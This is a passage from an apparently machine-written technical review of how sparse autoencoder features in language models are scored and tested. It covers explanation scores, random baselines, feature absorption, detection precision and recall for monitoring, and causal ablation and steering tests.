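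Simulation has a different weakness, in that a simple rule can outscore the simulator without using the explanation. In 2023, OpenAI released descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons, along with GPT-4's attempts to simulate their activations from those descriptions. The test set for each neuron mixes passages that activate it strongly with random ones, and the file lists the five passages with the strongest activations first. Chen's rule predicts 1 on every token of those five passages and 0 everywhere else. Across 400 neurons, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

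Such a rule can score well because the correlation pools all tokens, so identifying which passages contain a firing is enough to raise the score a lot. Suppose the activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 in one passage and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another. Predicting 1 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 1/√7, or 0.38, even though the predictions don't identify which token the neuron fired on.

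The comparison with GPT-4 shows that a pooled score of 0.160 is poor evidence of skill at predicting where a neuron fires. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used that order to get its score. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data, and the comparison covers neurons rather than dictionary features. When Chen compared tokens only with others in the same passage, GPT-4's predictions still had a correlation of 0.143 with the activations, so it had some ability to find the right token.

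It is less clear whether these flaws change which features look best. Chen scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answer options, on Neuronpedia's passages and on passages cut from ordinary text at random points. The average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The passages also differed in length and in how much of their text left the feature inactive, so where they were cut may not explain the whole drop. When the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on Neuronpedia's passages, the language models mostly gave the right one, so there is no sign that they relied on that rule, though there were few such cases.

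The randomly cut passages also provide the best evidence that descriptions carry information. On these passages, the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with each feature's own description and 0.013 with another feature's. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019 respectively, so both models gained almost nothing from the passages without the right description.

Fuzzing has a remedy that is just as simple, which is to draw the marks for silent passages from the same distribution as the marks for firing passages. Chen derived this remedy but did not implement it. If a rule returns yes for a share u of the firing passages and a share v of the silent ones, its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + u − v). The remedy makes u equal v for every rule that uses only the marks, so every such rule scores 0.5. Chen also found a data leak in the current version of the software that Paulo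 and colleagues released. For every feature, the language model that wrote the description had already received 10 of the 50 firing passages in the test.

### Models with random weights

Even a properly built test shows only that a description predicts when the feature fires. The feature might reflect something the model learned, or just a pattern in the text that would show up in any network. To tell these apart, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on language models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

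The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in three ways. The first version replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weights. The second did the same but kept the learned token vectors, and the third used the model as it was before training. As a control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the same word had no consistent vector.

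For the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The control shows that the test can fail, but passing requires only a consistent vector for each token, which a random network also has.

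Structure in a layer's input can survive random weights. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of amounts, most of them zero, and D holds one direction for each amount. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is (WD)z. The same few entries of z are still active, but along new directions, so a dictionary can still find them. Real layers also apply operations other than matrix multiplication, but experiments by Heap and colleagues with small random networks suggest that these operations preserve the structure or even strengthen it.

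Features of random models were simpler, however. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers handle more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average explanation scores fail to show that dictionaries find something in trained models, not that dictionaries find nothing there.

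A feature's high score should count for less when its description is about one word. A feature for "however" could come from any network that gives "however" its own vector. A feature for sarcasm is much harder to explain that way because sarcasm has no fixed vocabulary. Retraining provides a further check, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed with a random GPT-2.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

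Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model alone and made parts of the dictionary random. They compared ordinary dictionaries, mostly for Gemma 2 2B, with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction stays at its random starting point, and only the rest of the dictionary learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction may move, but its cosine with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
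- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and the dictionary learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

These baselines scored about as well as fully trained dictionaries on the usual tests, which suggests that the tests don't reward only learned features. The baselines scored 0.87 on explanation, compared with 0.90 for the trained dictionaries. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 in probing, which uses a single feature to sort labelled texts, and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing, which tries to change one fact about an entity (moving Paris to Japan, say) while leaving others alone.

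These figures make the baselines seem more random than they were. The near-equality comes mainly from the baseline with the soft-frozen decoder, which could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its initial direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that initial one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a cosine of 0.6 is far above chance. That baseline's encoder was also free to learn.

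The strict baselines did worse on most tests. In one comparison, the trained dictionary explained 85% of the variance in the model's activity, the soft-frozen one 79%, and the frozen decoder and frozen encoder about 60% each. On causal editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had explanation scores above 0.7. The exception was probing, where a fully frozen decoder matched the trained dictionary at 0.70 in one setting. This is less surprising given that probing uses only the activations, which the trained encoder determines, and picks the best of 73,728 features for each task.

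The experiment shows that features can get a score of 0.87 even when their decoder directions have stayed close to random vectors, so a good explanation doesn't establish that the decoder direction is right. It doesn't show that a random dictionary is as good as a trained one.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests the same point more directly in an audit of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for dictionaries. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, so that every feature fired exactly as before but would add some other feature's direction. The explanation score stayed at 0.790, while the causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Explanation scores test when a feature fires, not what direction it adds, so they can't justify steering on their own.

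Chanin also gave the dictionary random weights, with a threshold chosen to keep the usual number of features active, and its explanation score was still 0.694. Paulo and colleagues got a much lower result from a randomly initialised dictionary, whose features had a median detection score of 0.54. In their test, descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 and features of a trained dictionary scored 0.74. The two studies used different dictionaries and scoring procedures, so a figure for chance from one study can't be applied to another.

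### High reconstruction with the wrong features

Good reconstruction can't make up for a doubtful explanation score. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as seems to be true of real models. The researchers gave each dictionary the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

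All four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once.

When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions from 100 dimensions, so the task was possible, at least in that version. The other designs explained about 67% of the variance without finding the directions, and BatchTopK recovered only three. Real activity isn't a sum of independent random directions, so these percentages won't carry over to language models. Still, the bias towards common directions fits Peng and colleagues' finding that rare features are less likely to persist in wider dictionaries.

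### How large a difference has to be

Some of the gaps between trained dictionaries and baselines are small enough to be noise. Chanin ran SAEBench's explanation test five times on one dictionary, changing only the random seed of the test. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation s of 0.004. To compare two dictionaries with one run each, Chanin derives the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level:

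2.78 × √2 × s = 0.016

The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

Most of this noise comes from the choice of features. SAEBench averages over 1,000 random features, and when Chanin used the same 1,000 every time, the standard deviation halved to 0.002. Tests with fewer features are noisier. With 200 features and three runs, the standard deviation was 0.010, and the same formula, adjusted for three runs, gives a threshold of about 0.06. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 features, so their 0.03 gap between trained dictionaries and baselines may be only noise. The 0.096 gap between Chanin's trained and random dictionaries is well above the threshold.

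The threshold applies to averages over a dictionary, and comparing single features requires a much larger one. In the example with a detection score of 0.85, the standard error was 0.025, so two such features would have to differ by about 0.07 for the difference to be meaningful, even ignoring the other sources of variation that van der Ben and colleagues found.

Explanation scores are also poor at ranking similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one dictionary design with three seeds each and computed 34 measurements on them. Only seven of these could distinguish differences between the variants from the noise of retraining, and the explanation score was not among them.

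Two other SAEBench tests did so badly that Chanin advises against using them. Spurious correlation removal ablates the features most associated with, for example, gender, and checks whether a biased classifier of professions improves. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the features most associated with one profession and checks whether only that profession's classifier gets worse. When the tests ablated 500 features, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained for longer. On artificial data, the first test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. So a good score on either test is weak evidence that an edit will affect only its target. The most reliable test in the audit was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

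### Reporting a score with its baselines

A high explanation score is evidence that the description predicts when the feature fires, at least on text like the test passages. Monitoring requires this, and the results with swapped descriptions are good evidence that descriptions can do it. A description that fails even this easy test shouldn't appear on a dashboard. But the score uses passages chosen by whether the feature fires, so a monitor also needs a test that uses passages chosen by whether the concept is present.

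The number means little by itself, because chance can be 0.51 in one procedure and 0.69 in another. Anyone who reports an explanation score should report these baselines beside it, computed with the same procedure and the same scoring model:

- the score with another feature's description in place of the real one, on the same passages
- the score of the best rule that ignores the description, also on the same passages
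- the score of features from a dictionary with random weights, each with a description written for it

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about the explanation only if it beats the second baseline and falls to that baseline or below when the descriptions are swapped. The third baseline measures how much of the score a random direction would earn. If the claim is that the model learned the concept, the comparison should also include a dictionary trained on a randomised copy of the model. Training that dictionary takes a lot of compute, but the rules that ignore the description take almost none, and the swapped descriptions need only one more round of scoring.

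It also helps to express the score as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect result:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Chanin's trained dictionary scored 0.790, which is 58% of the way from 0.5 to a perfect score of 1, but only 31% of the way from 0.694, the score of the dictionary with random weights. If the random baseline were 0.69, the feature with a detection score of 0.85 would beat it by 0.16, about half the largest possible margin and several times the standard error. That would justify testing the feature as a detector on labelled text. It would not strengthen the case for steering with it, since the shuffled dictionary scored just as well as the original even though all its features wrote the wrong directions.

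## Testing whether the feature detects what its label says

To decide whether a feature can serve as a monitor, researchers have to pick texts by whether the concept is present, not by whether the feature fires, and count how often the feature is right. Once someone has labelled the texts and set an alarm threshold, every text falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) contain the concept and set off the alarm, while false negatives (FN) contain it and don't. False positives (FP) set off the alarm without containing the concept, and true negatives (TN) do neither. The usual measures are

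precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that do. Raising the threshold tends to lower both recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

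### Precision when the condition is rare

Suppose a condition occurs in 1 of 10,000 messages, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A million messages contain 100 real cases, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 999,900 messages, or 9,999 messages. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

In general, if the condition occurs in a share q of messages, and the monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f,

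precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

The same monitor would have a precision of 99% on a test set where half the messages are real cases. Precision on a balanced test set therefore can't be used as an estimate for real traffic, but recall and the false-positive rate can, provided the test texts resemble the traffic.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. By the rule used earlier for zero firings, demonstrating a rate that low would require running the monitor on about 32,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

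The monitor can still be useful with a precision of 0.9%, because it cuts the messages that need a closer look from a million to about 10,000 and misses only five real cases. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. Two monitors that read the same model's activity probably share some of their mistakes, so the second would help less than this.

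### Why the strongest examples reveal little about recall

Most descriptions of a feature are based on the passages where it fires most strongly. Suppose 1,000 passages in a sample contain a threat, and a feature fires on 300 of them. Someone reads the 40 strongest examples, finds a threat in every one, and labels the feature "threats". The 700 missed passages have an activation of zero, so they don't appear in any list of firing examples, however long. The same 40 passages could top the list if the feature fired on 950 of the 1,000.

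Detection scoring doesn't fix this, because few of the passages it randomly draws from those where the feature is inactive contain a threat. The strongest examples are also a poor guide to precision, because they only show how often the feature is right at high activations. A monitor with a low threshold will also flag passages where the feature activates weakly.

### Measuring sensitivity directly

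Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for cases a feature misses without using labels or a written description. They collected 15 short passages on which a feature fires and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. Adding a description of the feature to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general, so the researchers left descriptions out.

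They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but even among the 1,347 with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Ten passages give only a rough estimate for each feature, since one that fires on five could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. But chance doesn't explain all 82 low results, because if all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two would fire on half or fewer.

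A language model wrote the test passages, so they may lack what the examples have in common. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people a feature's firing examples next to one more passage, without revealing its source. People rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. So these features fail to fire on texts that people can't tell apart from the ones that activate them. Small changes to an input can also alter which features fire.

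Other statistics predicted sensitivity too weakly to replace the test. Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24 with explanation scores and almost no correlation with how often a feature fires or how close its decoder direction lies to its nearest neighbour. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. At a given width, it was higher in dictionaries with more active features per token.

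These averages cover only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their own examples after the examples were shortened. The two filters removed 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the larger ones. A feature for a rare hazard would probably not have been tested.

A feature can also have high sensitivity but low recall. Suppose a feature labeled "harmful requests" fires only on requests about explosives. The test would give the language model 15 examples about explosives, the model would write ten more, and the feature could score 1.0 while missing every request about poisons. Low sensitivity is a good reason to reject a feature as a monitor, but high sensitivity shows only that the feature fires consistently on the kind of text that activates it.

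### Absorption

Some missed cases are caused by feature absorption, a term from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) in *A is for Absorption*. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* illustrates it with a feature for words starting with L that doesn't fire on "lion". An accurate description of the word needs both this feature and a "lion" feature to be active. But because "lion" always starts with L, the dictionary can use the "lion" feature alone if that feature's decoder direction also includes the "starts with L" direction. The reconstruction is just as good with fewer active features, but the general feature now has an exception that isn't in its label.

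They reproduced it with artificial data built from four known directions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the dictionary recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare directions could occur only alongside the common one, the feature for the common direction stopped firing on those inputs. It was still never wrong when it fired, but its recall fell to 80% because it missed the 5% of inputs where both were active.

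The general feature's decoder direction stayed correct and only its encoder changed, so absorption is mainly a problem when monitoring with that feature. For steering, the specific feature is the more doubtful choice, because adding the "lion" direction would also add some of the "starts with L" direction.

The toy models also produced partial absorption. When the strength of the common direction varied slightly between inputs, its feature sometimes fired at 0.1 or 0.2 when it should have fired at about 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss these cases as well as those where the feature did not fire at all.

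The clearest case in a real model is the "starts with S" feature that misses "short", mentioned earlier. Chanin and colleagues found it in a dictionary of 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, where it had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On "short", a feature for that word fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" feature supplied the first-letter information on that word in place of the general feature.

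Absorption is harder to deal with than ordinary splitting. In one dictionary, words starting with L had one feature for the lower-case letter and another for the capital, and a monitor could read both. With absorption, it would have to read the general feature and every specific feature that fires in its place on some inputs, and the general feature's examples don't show which features those are. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Such misses are easy to find with a word list, but no such list exists for deception by the model, so a deception feature's exceptions could go unnoticed for a long time.

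### How later dictionary designs fare

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Since adjusting width or sparsity didn't remove it, researchers tried changing the training loss.

A Matryoshka dictionary has to reconstruct the activity from the first part of its feature list alone, as well as from the full list. If the first part contains a feature for "starts with L" but none for "lion", the general feature must fire on "lion" to get a good reconstruction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) showed on artificial data that this nesting avoids absorption where a standard dictionary doesn't. OrtSAE, another design, penalises decoder directions that are too similar.

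*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises pairs of features with similar decoder directions. For each feature in the pair, it squares the activations across a batch of tokens, adds them up and takes the square root, then adds the two results. Suppose 100 tokens start with L and four of them are "lion". Without absorption, the general feature fires on all 100 tokens and the "lion" feature on four, each at 1, so the penalty is √100 + √4 = 12. With absorption, the general feature fires on 96 tokens at 1 and the "lion" feature on four at √2, so the penalty rises to √96 + √8, or about 12.6. This discourages absorption, whereas the L1 penalty rewards it by falling from 104 to about 101.7.

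Jin and colleagues compared these designs on first letters. The absorption rate is roughly the share of cases in which the general feature should fire but a more specific one has replaced it:

| Design | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | Qwen3-8B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

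All three newer designs reduce absorption a lot on Gemma and Llama. In Jin and colleagues' results, Matryoshka has less absorption than C²R on both models, although they describe C²R as having the least. Matryoshka reconstructs slightly less well. On Gemma, where they trained each design five times, the gap between C²R and OrtSAE is within the noise. On Qwen, even the plain BatchTopK dictionary has almost no absorption, so the low rates there are probably due more to the model or the layer than to the design.

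Other designs show similar gains. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses features that can fire only when two underlying units are both active, and reports less absorption than selected baselines on Gemma 2 2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption than an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary, but the distilled dictionary's explanation scores dropped sharply when few features could fire at once.

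A low absorption rate is weak evidence that a particular monitor has no gaps, because these tests cover only the first letters of words. Chanin left absorption out of the 2026 audit of SAEBench because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries, like the other designs they tested, become less sensitive as they get wider. Someone choosing a dictionary for monitoring should probably still prefer a design with low absorption, and then measure its recall on the concept they care about.

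### A monitor that ranks perfectly and still gives false alarms

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) turned features of GPT-2 into a calibrated monitor for a single kind of sentence. An example is "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Munigety trained a small dictionary of 1,024 features on 2,000 such sentences and picked the ten features that best tracked which name was the answer. Munigety then tested each feature on 50 sentences where the name it tracked was the answer and 200 that didn't contain that name. All ten features had an AUC of 1.00, meaning that each had a higher activation on every sentence in the first group than on any in the second.

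The negatives make this test easy, because a feature that fired whenever "Mary" appeared anywhere would also score 1.00. Harder negatives would be sentences where Mary is the giver and Tom is the answer. Separate measurements suggest the features would do well on those too, since they activated much more strongly when their name was the answer, but the ratio varied from about 5 to 1 for one name to over 300 to 1 for another.

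Munigety then changed the inputs, first by using new places and objects and then by rewording the sentence ("After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to"). The AUC stayed at 1.00 and recall at 100%, but the false-positive rate, averaged over five features, rose from 1% to 3% with the new places and objects and to 4% with the reworded sentence.

This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the activations, while an alarm depends on their size. Suppose real cases always score above 25, and other sentences reach at most 2 in the familiar wording and 6 in the new wording. The AUC is 1.00 for both, but an alarm set at 4 makes no errors on the familiar wording and gives false alarms on the new wording. In the example with a million messages, going from a 1% to a 4% false-positive rate would raise false alarms from about 10,000 to 40,000.

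New names were a bigger problem. For eight names that weren't in the training sentences, the most active feature was never one of the ten. It was always one of three others, including one that was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Each of the ten features tracked a single name, so it shouldn't be expected to fire on others. But anyone who had used the training sentences to choose these ten for monitoring names in general would have chosen the wrong set.

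Munigety chooses the threshold by cost. With q, r and f as before, the expected cost per message is

q(1 − r) × cost of a miss + (1 − q) f × cost of a false alarm

In the worked scenario, a company's model sometimes addresses a reply to the wrong person. The scenario assumes that 2% of messages contain this error, that each miss costs $50 and that each false alarm costs $0.42. The best threshold cuts the cost per 1,000 messages from $1,000 to $8.96. But the features detect which name the model is about to give, not whether that name is wrong, so this figure isn't good evidence that the monitor would save money. GPT-2 also got every sentence right in Munigety's initial check of the task.

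The formula is still useful. At the same prices, the condition that occurs in 1 of 10,000 messages would cost $5,000 per million messages without a monitor. With a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, misses would cost $250 and false alarms about $4,200, so the monitor would save only about a tenth. At a false-positive rate of 4%, false alarms alone would cost about $16,800, so the company would do better without the monitor. If a miss cost a million dollars instead of $50, the monitor would be worth having at either rate. A threshold therefore needs testing on users' actual wording and at the condition's actual frequency.

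Combining monitors can reduce false alarms. Munigety paired the features with a handwritten rule that determined the answer from which name appeared twice. Requiring both to agree removed all false alarms and kept recall at 100%, but the rule had been tuned to the sentence patterns used in the test. When Munigety assumed that the rule would fail on 5% of real messages, recall for the pair could not exceed 94%.

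### Comparing the feature with a linear probe

A feature may pass all these tests and still be the wrong choice, because a simpler detector, such as a linear probe, may do better. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's activity x. It computes w · x + b and flags the input when the result exceeds a threshold. A ReLU feature does the same calculation with its encoder direction and offset, but these were trained to help reconstruct activity in general, whereas the probe was trained to detect this concept. The probe is therefore likely to do better on text similar to its training examples if there are plenty of them. With few examples, it might fit chance patterns in the sample, and an existing feature could do better.

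Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods trained directly on the model's activations, including linear probes. They chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured it on separate test data, so that the test results could not influence the choice. They did this once with the feature-based classifiers among the options and once without.

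With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a feature-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions, where features should have helped. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%, but adding features to the options gave no average improvement at any setting. In a direct comparison on data with up to half the labels flipped at random, a feature-based classifier did no better than an ordinary probe. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, such as being in another language, the feature-based classifiers often did worse.

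These classifiers used groups of features, and larger groups did better, so a monitor that uses only one feature would probably do even worse. Similarly, no single feature that Chanin and colleagues tested matched a linear probe at recognising first letters, and Anthropic's 2026 study found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

Features have done better on some individual datasets, and Kantamneni and colleagues cite two earlier reports of good results from feature-based classifiers, by Bricken and colleagues in 2024 and Gallifant and colleagues in 2025. Readable labels can also help. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English text, with test texts in another language. A language model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, putting "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for objects in scientific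 experiments last. Using only the top feature raised the AUC by 0.024 over using all eight, and the same method gained 0.052 on another task. On a third task, recognising politicians, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the classifier needed all eight. They had also hoped that features would be better at finding mislabelled data and concepts spread over several tokens, but simple methods without features did about as well after the researchers improved those methods.

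The strongest argument for using a feature is that it needs no training examples. Someone can search the feature descriptions for "threats" and have a detector at once. This study didn't test that approach, because it used labelled data to pick the features. But measuring the detector's recall takes labelled examples, and anyone who has them can also train a probe. A feature is most useful as a monitor when there are enough real cases to test a detector but too few to train one, or as a way to find cases that nobody thought to label. In other situations, a feature should beat a probe on the same test set before anyone relies on it.

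## Testing what happens when the feature is changed

A detection test doesn't change the model, so it can't show whether a feature is fit for steering. In a causal test, researchers run the model once normally and once with the feature removed or amplified, then compare the outputs. Almost any large change to the model's internal activity alters what it writes, so the results are easy to misread, and researchers have to be most careful about the controls.

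### The steps of a causal test

A sound test of one feature has five parts:

1. Before the test, write down what should change, such as the probability of certain tokens or the share of answers that flip.
2. Ablate the feature on texts where it fires and record the change in the output.
3. Amplify it on neutral texts at a range of coefficients, some of them negative.
4. Repeat both steps with random directions of equal size and with other features that are about equally active.
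5. Count a change only if the output is still coherent.

The coefficient should be tested at a range of values because a low one may do nothing and a high one usually produces gibberish. Arad and colleagues tried 12 values from 0.2 to 20. For their largest test they tried 14 values from 0.4 to 100, using five instructions to choose each feature's value and five others to score the feature. Separate instructions are needed because the best of 14 noisy results looks good even for a feature that does nothing. Control directions need the same procedure, since a feature tested at 14 values has more chances to score well by luck than a control tested at one.

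Coefficients from different papers are not comparable. Arad and colleagues scale theirs to the prompt, while Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, multiply theirs by the feature's peak activation over a whole dataset. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) shows that the rule for setting the strength can change the outcome even when the model, dictionary, features and inputs stay the same. It is safest to report the length of the added vector along with the coefficient.

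Subtracting a feature, by using a negative coefficient, can reveal effects that adding it doesn't. Danilov and colleagues studied how Google's Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. Adding some features made the text more literary, while subtracting the same features made a character talk like an AI assistant. Labels based only on adding these features would have been incomplete.

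The measuring code needs testing too. Li first ran the ablation comparison on altered copies of each dictionary with known right answers. In one copy, Li reordered and rescaled the features without changing what they add, so every pair should have matched, and all 640 did. In another, Li kept the decoder directions but shuffled the encoder directions, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

### Subtracting the reconstruction error

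As the two-number example showed, replacing the activity with the decoder's output also discards whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The difference between a run with this replacement and the untouched model therefore combines the effect of changing the feature with the effect of losing the unreconstructed part.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by using the full reconstruction as the baseline. Let φ stand for the rest of the model, from this layer to the scores it gives each token. The effect of removing feature i is

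Δ = φ(x̂ − f_i d_i) − φ(x̂)

Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so the only difference between them is the feature. The other solution is to put the error back, which amounts to subtracting the feature from the real activity:

Δ = φ(x − f_i d_i) − φ(x)

The two formulas remove the same vector but start from different points. They can give different results because later layers aren't linear. The second formula is the better guide to what will happen when someone edits the model's real activity.

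A dictionary's reconstruction error can easily be larger than the edit being tested. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary whose reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.89 with the real activity and a squared error of 0.21 relative to its squared length, which implies an error nearly half as long as the activity. The 16 features they most wanted to test made up only 5.7% of the activity's length. They subtracted the features from the real activity, so the error didn't affect their results. If they had included the error in the comparison, they would have attributed to those features a disturbance about eight times their size.

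### Random directions and equally active features

Steering with random directions shows how much of an effect comes from the size of the intervention. Danilov and colleagues steered with each feature at coefficients of 2 and −2 on 12 prompts, which gave 72 texts in six groups of 12. They used a language model to check for a consistent change, and a feature passed if the change appeared in at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two groups. They ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, scaled like the features, and 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a feature differs from a random direction.

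The content of the effects distinguished features from random directions better. Of the random directions that passed, 69% to 85% had effects that were faint or varied between groups of prompts, compared with 21% to 26% of the features. Eight of the 108 features at layer 9 made a character behave like an AI assistant, and no random direction did. This last result is only suggestive, because if random directions had that effect as often as the features, a sample of 36 would still contain none about 6% of the time.

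A random direction may also point somewhere the model's activity never goes, which makes it a weak control. Similarly active features are a stricter one. Hoang and colleagues picked small groups of features that fired on nearly every example of a task and ablated each group in Gemma 2 2B. As controls, they ablated 20 other groups of the same size with similar firing rates and activations. In one task, the prompt shows which trigger words go with which label, and the model has to label a new list. Removing nine features from a TopK dictionary cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the control groups left it at 93.6% on average. In a copying task with a ReLU dictionary, removing five features cut accuracy to 95.7% and removing the control groups cut it to 98.3%, so more than a third of the drop would have happened with any similarly active features.

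Controls matter all the more because dictionaries with random parts can do fairly well on tests of causal editing, as Korznikov and colleagues found.

### What ablation misses

Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever at least one of two features is active, and both are active on a prompt. Ablating only one leaves the answer unchanged, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both removes the answer.

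Danilov and colleagues give two reasons why ablating one feature in a real model may not change its behaviour, even when the concept matters. A dictionary may split one concept across several features, so the others still represent it after one is removed. The model can also pick up the same information at several tokens, so removing a feature at one token leaves the information at the others. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed behaviour they already knew was tied to it. The remedy is to ablate the whole group of related features, at every token where they fire, before concluding that a concept has no effect.

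Steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several, so redundancy doesn't hide its effect. But steering can also produce behaviour that the feature never causes at its normal strength. For someone who only wants to steer, what the direction can do when amplified matters more than what the model would lose if the feature were ablated.

Later parts of the model can also offset an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it isn't a reaction to damage. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they found components that already opposed the main signal in the undamaged model, in proportion to its strength. Suppose the main component adds 10 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 3, for a total of 7. Deleting the main component also removes the opposition,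 so the score falls by 7 and not by 10. They fitted

E(λ) = own + γλ

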